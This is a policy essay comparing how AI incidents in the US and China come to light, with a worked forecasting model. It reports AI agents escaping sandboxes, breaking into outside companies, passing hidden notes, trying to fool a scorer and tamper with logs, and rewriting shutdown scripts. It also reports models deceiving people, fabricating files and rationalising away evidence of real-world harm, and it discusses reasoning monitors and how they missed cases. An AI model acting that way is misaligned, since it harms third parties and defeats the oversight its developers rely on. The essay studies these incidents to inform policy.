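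Z.ai and MiniMax themselves announced that their models could attack computers, and DeepSeek hired the evaluator that found its model tampering with a shutdown script. Forecasters relying on the record of hidden leaks and falsified blueprints would have wrongly expected the companies to conceal such findings. The companies were reporting what models did in tests, however, which is easier than admitting that someone was hurt. The accident record would also not have led anyone to expect xAI and Mistral to score as badly as the Chinese companies, or Anthropic to score four times as high as xAI under the same government.

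## What AI incidents in the United States and China reveal, and what they hide

Until the summer of 2026, forecasters had almost no serious accidents at AI developers to compare with those in mines and reactors. They now know of several, nearly all at American companies, which at face value is the reverse of what Drexel and Kelley predicted. But the public learns only of incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so how each case came to light matters as much as what happened.

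### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off many of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. The models got out of the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions.

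According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had begun in May during training, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started leaving each other notes on an internal server. On 26 May, one of them used the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. When the server failed on 4 July, security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

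Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

About seven weeks passed between the internal team's first sighting and the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI already had a monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests. After trying the monitor on the records, OpenAI later found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

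OpenAI let outside investigators work at its offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Until then, most people had assumed that one or two agents were responsible. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it and tried to tamper with logs. By OpenAI's account, this effort was pointless because the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents refused to join in, and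 a few tried to stop the others from copying private data.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates cover the attack but leave out May and June, when the company missed early warnings, and most of the following week, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. The public has only OpenAI's account of those periods.

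### Four incidents that Anthropic had missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic started on 23 July and found three break-ins by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It told its testing partner and tried to reach the three victims on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

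In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside computers ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data.
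- An internal research model looked through about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The company had overlooked the earliest case for about seven months.

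A developer that has never searched its records for incidents can honestly report a clean record and still be wrong. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic's own search missed a batch of records that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

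Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was not in one. Researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. One of Anthropic's new monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

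Few companies volunteer that their first account was too favorable to their own product. Anthropic also gave METR broader terms than OpenAI did, with at least eight weeks of access, records from outside the incident dates, and permission for employees to share confidential information.

### Other American cases and OpenAI's pauses

More disclosures followed within weeks. On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access that time. On 6 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a hacking test. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies, according to The Indian Express. The same month, the Australian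 government announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a health portal.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). Most were far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that the attack was not just one company's bad luck.

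OpenAI stopped work several times. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and at the end of that month its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access again, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent this. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and now keeps frontier training off the live internet.

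These pauses slowed OpenAI in a race it wants to win, so they are better evidence of caution than a written policy. The September failure also shows that an organisation can understand a problem, announce a remedy and still repeat the mistake, as Chinese officials did after SARS. OpenAI found its second failure quickly and disclosed it publicly, but it decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

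### What is known about China

Nobody has published a case in which a Chinese developer's model broke into another company during a test. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 200 documents and interviews with a dozen experts and industry insiders. Reuters found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown. It did find at least 20 studies since 2025 in which such agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, mostly in experiments designed to provoke failures.

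The closest Chinese parallel to the American incidents is also one of the earliest, and the developers disclosed it themselves. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team with ties to Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of severe alerts about the team's training servers. The agent had been probing the internal network, and some of its traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, although nobody had instructed it to do either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that the agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer.

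The ROME team published its account of the incident about seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. As at OpenAI, a security alarm revealed the problem before the people training the model noticed it. But the team put the account in a subsection on training data, deep in a long paper, where few people outside the field would see it. Chinese developers evidently do not hide every failure, but one case cannot show how many they hide.

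The better-known case concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August Frontier Security, an American start-up, announced that the model had escaped from a sandbox during a test of its hacking skills. Moonshot had no part in the test. Frontier ran it with free software from AISI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The model was able to reach some websites and downloaded the test's answers from GitHub, but it attacked nobody. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, admitted that the sandbox had a leak but thought a model with proper guardrails would not have used it.

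According to 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), AISI rejected the claims about its software as inaccurate and irresponsible because users have to configure it for their own tests. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an automatically written entry in an international database, then placed the test in the UK, although an American company had run it independently. Anyone counting incidents from such databases would repeat the error.

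Kimi K3 left the sandbox through a gap that was already there, as the Claude models had, and did much less once outside. Frontier's result is also little evidence that Chinese models are unusually prone to this, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behaved worse when they ran with reduced safeguards. Moonshot did not build the sandbox or watch the test, so the episode provides evidence about its model's behaviour but almost no evidence about how carefully the company contains models in its own facilities.

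Most of the deception that Baptista and Chen reported in September came from academic studies. In March, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for a simulated contract. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim about their product in 84 to 88 percent of sessions. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had learned from earlier rounds. American models behaved similarly. A second study, with researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, tested 11 agents with broken tools and missing files. Agents running on both countries' models sometimes guessed answers or fabricated files instead of admitting failure.

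Chinese researchers were free to publish these unflattering results about Chinese products. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also put his name to a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Publishing an experiment is still much easier than admitting that a company's model attacked someone, and no Chinese company has had to decide in public whether to make such an admission.

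### How Chinese state media covered the American cases

Chinese state media reported the American failures prominently and used them to promote Chinese models. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, published *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026). The article compared the attack to *The Terminator* and gave the main facts correctly, but its headline and much of its text were about GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used in its investigation. It ended with American internet users urging OpenAI to learn from China's openness.

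In September the Korean service of Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases and accurately repeated METR's figures. It then presented open-weight models as the answer for worried customers, because they are cheaper and customers can run them on their own computers. Running a model locally can keep a company's data from leaking to the developer, but it does not prevent an agent from attacking somebody else. Xinhua also wrote that OpenAI had used the Chinese model to solve the case, but it was Hugging Face that had done so. It praised Kimi K3 as the basis for an American legal product and left out the model's sandbox escape the month before.

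Both articles were written for foreign readers, so they are better evidence of the image China wants to project than of what its officials believe. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said that models escaping from tests showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say whether she meant American companies, Chinese ones or both. Censors did not keep the Kimi K3 story from people in China. The article by 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, appeared on a major news portal on 8 August and joked that luckily the model had only peeked at the answers.

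### Why silence cannot decide the question

Each case reached the public by a different route:

| Case | Who noticed it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' attack on RubyGems | Independent researchers, months later | Independent researchers |
| First three Claude incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic |
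| Fourth Claude incident | Anthropic, about seven months later | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 in a British test | AISI | AISI |
| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | The developers, in a technical paper |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Frontier Security |

Outsiders exposed several of the American cases, and one company's disclosure led another to look for incidents of its own. China has fewer people in a position to expose incidents or prompt companies to look for them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had incidents like OpenAI's, since they "might not be publicly reported".

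An invented example shows how far this could distort the comparison. Suppose country A has 10 incidents in a year. Its developers notice 80 percent of them and report 90 percent of those, so the public learns of 7.2 on average (10 × 0.8 × 0.9). Country B has 20 incidents, but its developers notice 50 percent and report 5 percent of those, so the public learns of 0.5 on average (20 × 0.5 × 0.05). Although B has twice as many incidents, the public learns of more than 14 times as many in A.

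Now suppose that B is a careful country with only two incidents a year. Its developers notice half of them and report half of those, so the public again learns of 0.5 a year on average. If incidents are independent, the chance of a year with no known incidents depends only on that average, so it is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, for both versions of B.

| Country | Incidents | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Known to the public | Chance of a silent year |
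|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% | 90% | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| B, careless and secretive | 20 | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| B, careful | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 61% |
| B, careless but open | 20 | 80% | 90% | 14.4 | Less than one in a million |

Someone who started with even odds on whether B was careful, or careless and secretive, should still have even odds after a year with no reported incidents. Such a year can rule out the last row, a country that has many serious incidents and reports them freely, but hardly anyone thinks that describes China. So the shortage of known Chinese incidents should neither reassure a critic of China nor count as proof of a cover-up.

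Evidence that does not depend on Chinese companies' reports is more useful. Foreigners can test open-weight models themselves. A foreign victim of a runaway Chinese agent could also speak freely, as Hugging Face did, so the lack of any known victim counts in China's favour. It counts only slightly, because victims may not notice a break-in, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs.

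Chinese developers may also have had fewer chances for this kind of accident. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed all happened during tests of hacking ability, and Chinese developers may run fewer of these tests. All three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index failed on risk assessment, so their apparent safety here could come from doing less safety work. Z.ai is an exception, since it trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

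Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered another explanation in September, suggesting that Chinese models might have to advance further before they caused such incidents. The dates only partly support this. If Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, as CAISI estimated in the spring, China should not have a model comparable to the one that attacked Hugging Face until about March 2027. But the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, so Chinese models should have reached its level by about September. Chinese regulators told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was only three to six months behind, which would make both dates earlier. These dates are rough because the estimates compare released models, but Xu's explanation weakens with each month.

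### What the physical record led forecasters to expect

Democracies also had terrible reactor and chemical plant accidents, but they were usually better at finding out what had happened and making it public. Much of what American AI companies did in 2026 fits that pattern. OpenAI admitted its role one day after discovering it, far sooner than TEPCO acknowledged the Fukushima meltdowns. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three incidents. It had begun searching two days after OpenAI's announcement, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

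Insiders also spoke out. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" when he left. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic described existential dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. Baptista and Chen found no comparable pressure on Chinese companies from whistleblowers or executives who want to slow down.

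Regulators in other democracies have responded too. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think the Act exempts these tests as research, so any investigation may fail.

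Other parts of the American record fit the expected pattern less well. Within a few months, four of the world's best-funded developers let models break into other organisations' systems. These incidents weaken the claim that companies in a democracy will contain dangerous technology carefully from the start more than they weaken the narrower claim that democracies respond better after an accident.

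That response still depended heavily on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI chose its investigators and the dates they could examine, and METR needed Anthropic's agreement to investigate. An airline cannot choose which dates investigators examine after a crash. OpenAI's admission is also weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's. OpenAI knew that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, while Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. Independent researchers had to uncover the attack on RubyGems.

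The American cases also share some causes with older industrial accidents. An early warning failed to reach the right people at OpenAI, and both companies largely investigated themselves. Robinson's complaint about culture and OpenAI's denial resemble accounts of Challenger. The difference so far is how much of this the public knows.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would use Chinese and American models of the same capability, give them the same kind of test, and hold their developers to the same reporting requirements. No existing evidence meets all three conditions. The contract-bidding experiment comes closest to meeting the first two, and it found little difference between the countries' models. The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 used the same tests for every model, but Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the American models at hacking.

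Researchers could run a better comparison without anyone's permission. They could choose an open-weight Chinese model and an American one with similar hacking scores, put both in identical sandboxes with the same deliberate leak, and count how often each went out of bounds. With 100 runs of each, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5's 80 percent and its successors' 30 percent would be unmistakable. The experiment would show how the models behave when a sandbox leaks, but not whether their developers normally leave leaks in their sandboxes or read the records afterwards.

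Only the developers can supply that information. If serious incidents happen about once in 23,500 ordinary test runs, as in Anthropic's first search, a developer would need roughly 70,000 runs without one before it could reasonably claim a lower rate, and outsiders will never see that many. Companies in both countries would have to report how many runs they made, how many they checked, what they found and how long each warning took to reach someone who could stop the test. METR also wants independent investigators to be allowed to run the models involved in the worst incidents and study their training data.

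Trump and Xi took a small step in this direction when they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Thorbecke points out that China declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line in 2023, after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon. Another weakness of the new channel is that governments can report only what they know. Beijing could not report an escape that a Chinese company or provincial office had hidden from it, and Washington could not report one that an American company had missed because it had not searched its records.

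## Turning the record into a forecast for a particular case

An official deciding whether to restrict a Chinese model, or how heavily to guard an American one, can't wait until companies in both countries publish their test records. She has to combine the industrial record with the little direct evidence about AI, and forecasters have a method for doing this.

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out how those cases ended, and places the new case among them. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains the method with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the most experienced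 member said that about 40 percent had given up and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools hardly used the result.

A forecaster usually also knows something about the case itself. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains how to combine that knowledge with the record of similar cases. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If he can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, his judgement scores 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1) on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight. He should therefore move 0.6 of the way from the average to his own estimate and predict 8,800 copies. If his judgement were less accurate, he should stay closer to 4,000.

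Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the units can help. For example, a new aircraft and a new drug cost very different amounts to develop, but a forecaster can compare the percentage by which each went over budget. For AI, a forecaster can likewise compare the number of accidents in an authoritarian state's industries with the number in a democracy's, and ask whether the ratio will be similar for the two states' AI developers.

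### Carrying a result to a new setting

Computer scientists call this kind of question transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine doctors who want to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where people are older. Suppose, using invented figures, that the treatment cures 20 percent of younger patients and 10 percent of older ones. If 70 percent of people in Los Angeles are young, it will cure 17 percent of patients there. If only 40 percent of New Yorkers are young, it will cure 14 percent in New York. The New York figure is right only if patients of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

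Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that nobody recorded age, only language skill, which varies with age but has no effect on the treatment. The two cities have different scores. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, doctors need to adjust the Los Angeles result. If they differ only because New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, the result applies unchanged. The recorded data could be identical in both situations, so doctors have to know why the cities differ.

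The label "authoritarian" may resemble language skill in this example. It often accompanies poverty, haste, censorship and weak courts, and these differ greatly in how likely they are to affect an AI developer. Pearl and Bareinboim would have a forecaster mark each cause that might work differently in the two settings and assume that the unmarked ones work the same way. If she marks all of them, nothing from the accident record carries over to AI. They also observe that researchers would rather list threats to a comparison, which looks prudent, than state the assumptions that would justify it, which invites criticism. A forecaster who has listed the differences between reactors and AI models still has to state which causes she assumes work the same way in both.

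The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) that a result from one place is evidence about another only if the same cause can operate in both and everything else the cause needs is present in the new place. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025) illustrates this with a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. Officials expected the tax to raise prices and so reduce sales, but manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and did not need to raise prices as much. Even a higher price reduces sales only if shoppers notice it.

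Fear of punishment can cause an industrial accident when a manager hides a leak from inspectors and it grows until the plant explodes. This depends on outsiders not seeing the leak. An engineer at a Chinese AI company may be just as afraid to report a fault, but once the company releases the model, foreigners can find the fault themselves.

### A worked forecast

R is the accident rate in an authoritarian state's physical industries divided by the rate in a democracy's. The share of that difference that carries over to AI is w, a number between 0 and 1. The estimated ratio for AI is then R^w, which is 1 (no difference) if nothing carries over (w = 0) and R if everything does (w = 1). The values of R and w below are illustrative, because R depends on the industry and nobody has measured w.

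Suppose R is 4 because old equipment and untrained staff double the accident rate, and concealment and weak inspection double it again. A leading AI company has modern equipment and skilled staff, so only the second doubling carries over. This makes w 0.5 and the estimate 4^0.5 = 2. If the company's foreign users and its engineers' freedom to change jobs remove half of that effect, w falls to 0.25 and the estimate to 4^0.25, or about 1.4.

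Raising R to the power w moves a good record and an equally bad one toward 1 by the same factor. If w is 0.5, an R of 4 becomes 2 and an R of one-quarter becomes one-half. On a logarithmic scale, this is the same as the publisher's correction, except that it moves the estimate toward "no difference" instead of toward the average book. R has to be the ratio of actual accidents, not reported ones. The two countries in the earlier example each reported 12 leaks, so their reported ratio is 1, but their true ratio is 2.

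The next step is to update the estimate using direct evidence about AI developers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that Chinese developers fail at the same rate as American ones, a 50 percent chance that they fail at twice the rate, and a 25 percent chance that they fail at four times the rate. She then learns that DeepSeek paid for an outside test and that the tester published an embarrassing result about shutdown scripts. She judges this more likely if Chinese developers are careful. She also learns that all three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index failed on risk assessment, which she judges more likely if they are careless.

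| Failure rate compared with American developers | Starting belief | Chance of the published test | Belief after it | Chance of the failing grades | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 25% | 60% | 37.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Twice | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Four times | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 70% | 19% |
| Typical estimate (geometric mean) | 2.0 | | 1.7 | | 1.9 |

She gets each new belief by multiplying the old one by the chance of the evidence, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. For the published test, the products are 15, 20 and 5, which total 40, so "same" becomes 15/40, or 37.5 percent. With these inputs, the good and bad news nearly cancel out. She must not use the same fact twice. If she has already lowered w because foreigners can test Chinese models, she can update on what the tests found but not on the fact that they are possible.

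Other reasonable inputs change the answer much more. The next table uses the ratios for Chinese aviation compared with North American aviation and Chinese coal mining compared with US coal mining, the average of the two, and the invented ratio of 4.

| Reference class | R | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Aviation and coal, averaged as ratios | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
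| Illustrative middle case | 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Coal mining | 17 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.4 |

The choice of reference class affects the forecast most. With w at 0.5, switching from aviation to coal raises the estimate elevenfold, whereas raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 in the middle case only doubles it. The reference class also determines whether the forecast favours China or the United States. A lower w can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it, so two analysts who agree about how AI works could reach opposite conclusions if one used aviation as the reference class and the other used coal.

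Even the range from 1.4 to 2.8 is probably too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time, and that people are more overconfident about subjects they know less about.

The same formula can estimate how much slow and dishonest responses increase the harm from each failure. Suppose they triple the harm from an industrial accident. For a model on the developer's own servers, where a quick response can prevent most of the harm, w might be 0.75, which gives an increase of 3^0.75, or about 2.3 times. For an open-weight model, w might be 0.25, which gives about 1.3 times. If failures are also twice as frequent, total harm would be about 4.6 times as high for the hosted model and 2.6 times as high for the open-weight one.

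A ratio also doesn't measure how likely an accident is. In 2026, four of the five American companies in the index disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. If that means a company has an 80 percent chance of such an incident in a year, doubling the rate would cut its chance of avoiding one from 20 percent to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so its risk would rise only from 80 to 96 percent. For a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 percent, the same ratio would nearly double the risk. Officials therefore need to decide which kind of failure they are forecasting before they choose numbers.

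### Four cases

A fair forecast compares each organisation with a similar one in a democracy. Otherwise the ratio will include effects of secrecy or poverty that have nothing to do with elections.

| Case | Reference class | Fair comparison | R | w | R^w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Chinese developer with foreign users | Chinese industry as a whole | American commercial developer | 4 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
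| Secret military or intelligence programme | Secret weapons programmes | A democracy's secret programme | 4 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Security service running stolen weights | Stolen cyberweapons, and machines run without their maker's help | A democracy's security service with a stolen model | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| North Korea | Poor, closed states using imported technology | A democracy with equally little AI expertise | 10 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

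**A commercial Chinese developer** such as Z.ai or Moonshot has a low w because its staff can leave, its researchers publish, and foreigners test its models. A forecaster could instead account for these advantages in the reference class by weighting airlines and mines equally. R would then be 1.5 and w could stay at 0.5, which gives 1.2. Using both the lower R and the lower w would give 1.1, but it would count foreign scrutiny twice.

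A difference of 20 to 40 percent is small compared with the differences among companies in the same country, so a forecaster should spend more time on the company than on its government. She should lower her estimate if the company permanently withheld a finished model because of a safety test, and raise it if a foreign victim identified a runaway agent that the company had kept quiet about. If Beijing cut off foreign users and testers, w might return to 0.5 and the estimate to 2.

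**A secret military or intelligence programme** has a high w because it lacks the features that lower w for a commercial developer. Mayak and Sverdlovsk belong in the reference class, but so do Windscale and the American nuclear arsenal. R is a guess here, since outsiders know neither how much these programmes did nor how often they failed. Comparing a secret Chinese programme with Anthropic would be unfair. If secrecy alone doubles the failure rate in any country, the ratio would rise from 2.8 to 5.7, and half of the 5.7 would be due to secrecy.

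Evidence about a secret programme will probably arrive late and be hard to interpret. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, the victim of an AI agent that escaped from a military laboratory might mistake the intrusion for ordinary espionage and never learn that it was an accident. Gaps in published research can be better evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If leading researchers at several Chinese companies stopped publishing in the same year, forecasters should use the numbers for a secret programme instead of those for a commercial developer.

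**A security service running stolen weights** would not have trained the model. The original developer's choices would still affect the model's behaviour, so w should be lower than for a home-built programme. But the service would run the model without the people who know its faults, and probably without the developer's monitoring software.

In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script 3.3 times as often without DeepSeek's outer filters, which a thief who took only the weights would not get. If other failures rose by as much, a Chinese service running a stolen American model would have nearly seven times the failure rate of the model's developer (2 × 3.3). A democracy's service would have 3.3 times the rate, so most of the extra danger would come from the theft rather than the thief's political system. This estimate is rough because it relies on one test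 of one behaviour, and a skilled service could write its own filters.

Stolen hacking tools are the nearest precedent. In 2017 unknown hackers published EternalBlue, an attack tool they had taken from the US National Security Agency. North Korea used it in WannaCry, a program that demanded ransoms, and Russia used it in NotPetya. Both programs spread far beyond any useful target. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iranian centrifuges, also spread around the world, but it did little harm elsewhere because its designers had made it act only on particular equipment. Three famous cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that unintended damage depends partly on how well an attacker understands a tool and how carefully he limits it.

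American agencies' best-known accusations are about distillation, not the theft of weights. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024. A company that distils a model still trains its own, with its own staff and tools, so it belongs with the commercial developers. The White House has warned that distillation can strip out guardrails, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes these as meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which has little to do with containing an agent.

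Theft of the weights themselves is plausible, though. RAND, an American policy institute, devised a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from 4 December that both companies are at or just below level 3. That level keeps out criminals but not skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems. But in August it had described the most sophisticated state attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

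China and Russia are the most likely thieves because they have the most capable hackers among authoritarian states, but they would want different things from a stolen model. As Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Russia has too few chips to make money by selling access to the model, and the weights alone would teach a thief little about how to build the next one. Russia would therefore probably use the model itself, perhaps for espionage or hacking. A thief also has a reason to hide the model, because a developer could train a secret passphrase into it and recognise a stolen copy by its response, as Banerjee points out in *dave banerjee's shortform*. If the thief hid it, foreign researchers could not test it and warn of its faults.

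The estimate should fall if the thieves also took the developer's monitoring software or recruited some of its engineers. It should rise if the service connected the model to the internet or let it choose its own targets. Unlike most forecasts about authoritarian states, this one depends partly on American decisions, because OpenAI and Anthropic can make their weights harder to steal.

**North Korea** is more likely to download an open-weight model than to steal a closed one. R is 10 in the table because the country's factories may be far more dangerous than a democracy's, but outsiders have almost no data on them. w is only 0.4 because much of that danger presumably comes from old machines and missing spare parts, whereas a downloaded model is identical to everyone else's copy. Varying R from 3 to 30 moves the estimate from 1.6 to 3.9.

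The causes of accidents that do carry over to AI are severe. When a new North Korean destroyer toppled over at its launch in May 2025, Kim Jong Un, who was watching, called the failure a criminal act, and the authorities detained several officials within days. An engineer who had seen that would hesitate to report that an AI agent had stopped obeying instructions. The WannaCry ransomware attack, attributed to North Korea, also suggests poor preparation. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, but the attackers could not reliably tell which victims had paid, and the program stopped spreading when a British researcher registered a web address that it checked.

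North Korea has few advanced chips. If it ran one agent for every thousand a large American company ran, and each was ten times as likely to fail, it would have one failure for every hundred at the American company. Each failure could do more harm, though, since North Korea would probably use its agents to attack banks and foreign governments. Signs that it had bought many more chips, or rented computing power abroad through front companies, should therefore change the forecast more than another industrial accident there would.

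### Common errors

**Choosing only famous disasters** usually makes a large or fast-growing country look too dangerous. People remember the explosion at Tianjin, but not that Chinese airlines completed 42 million flights for each major accident. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts judging their own foresight may mostly recall memorable cases in which a strong first impression proved right. A list of accidents with no measure of activity beside it is a sign of this error. The error does the most damage when a forecaster chooses R. With w at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 if the forecaster considers only coal mines and 1.2 if they average mines with airlines.

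Treating "authoritarian" as one kind of state can make the estimate too high or too low. A simple average of the airline accident rates for North Asia (0.18 per million flights) and for Russia and its neighbours (2.26) is 1.22, close to North America's 1.33. An analyst who used that average would conclude that political systems make no difference to aviation safety, and would badly misjudge both China and Russia. If "Russia" could replace "China" in a forecast with no other changes, the forecaster has probably made this mistake.

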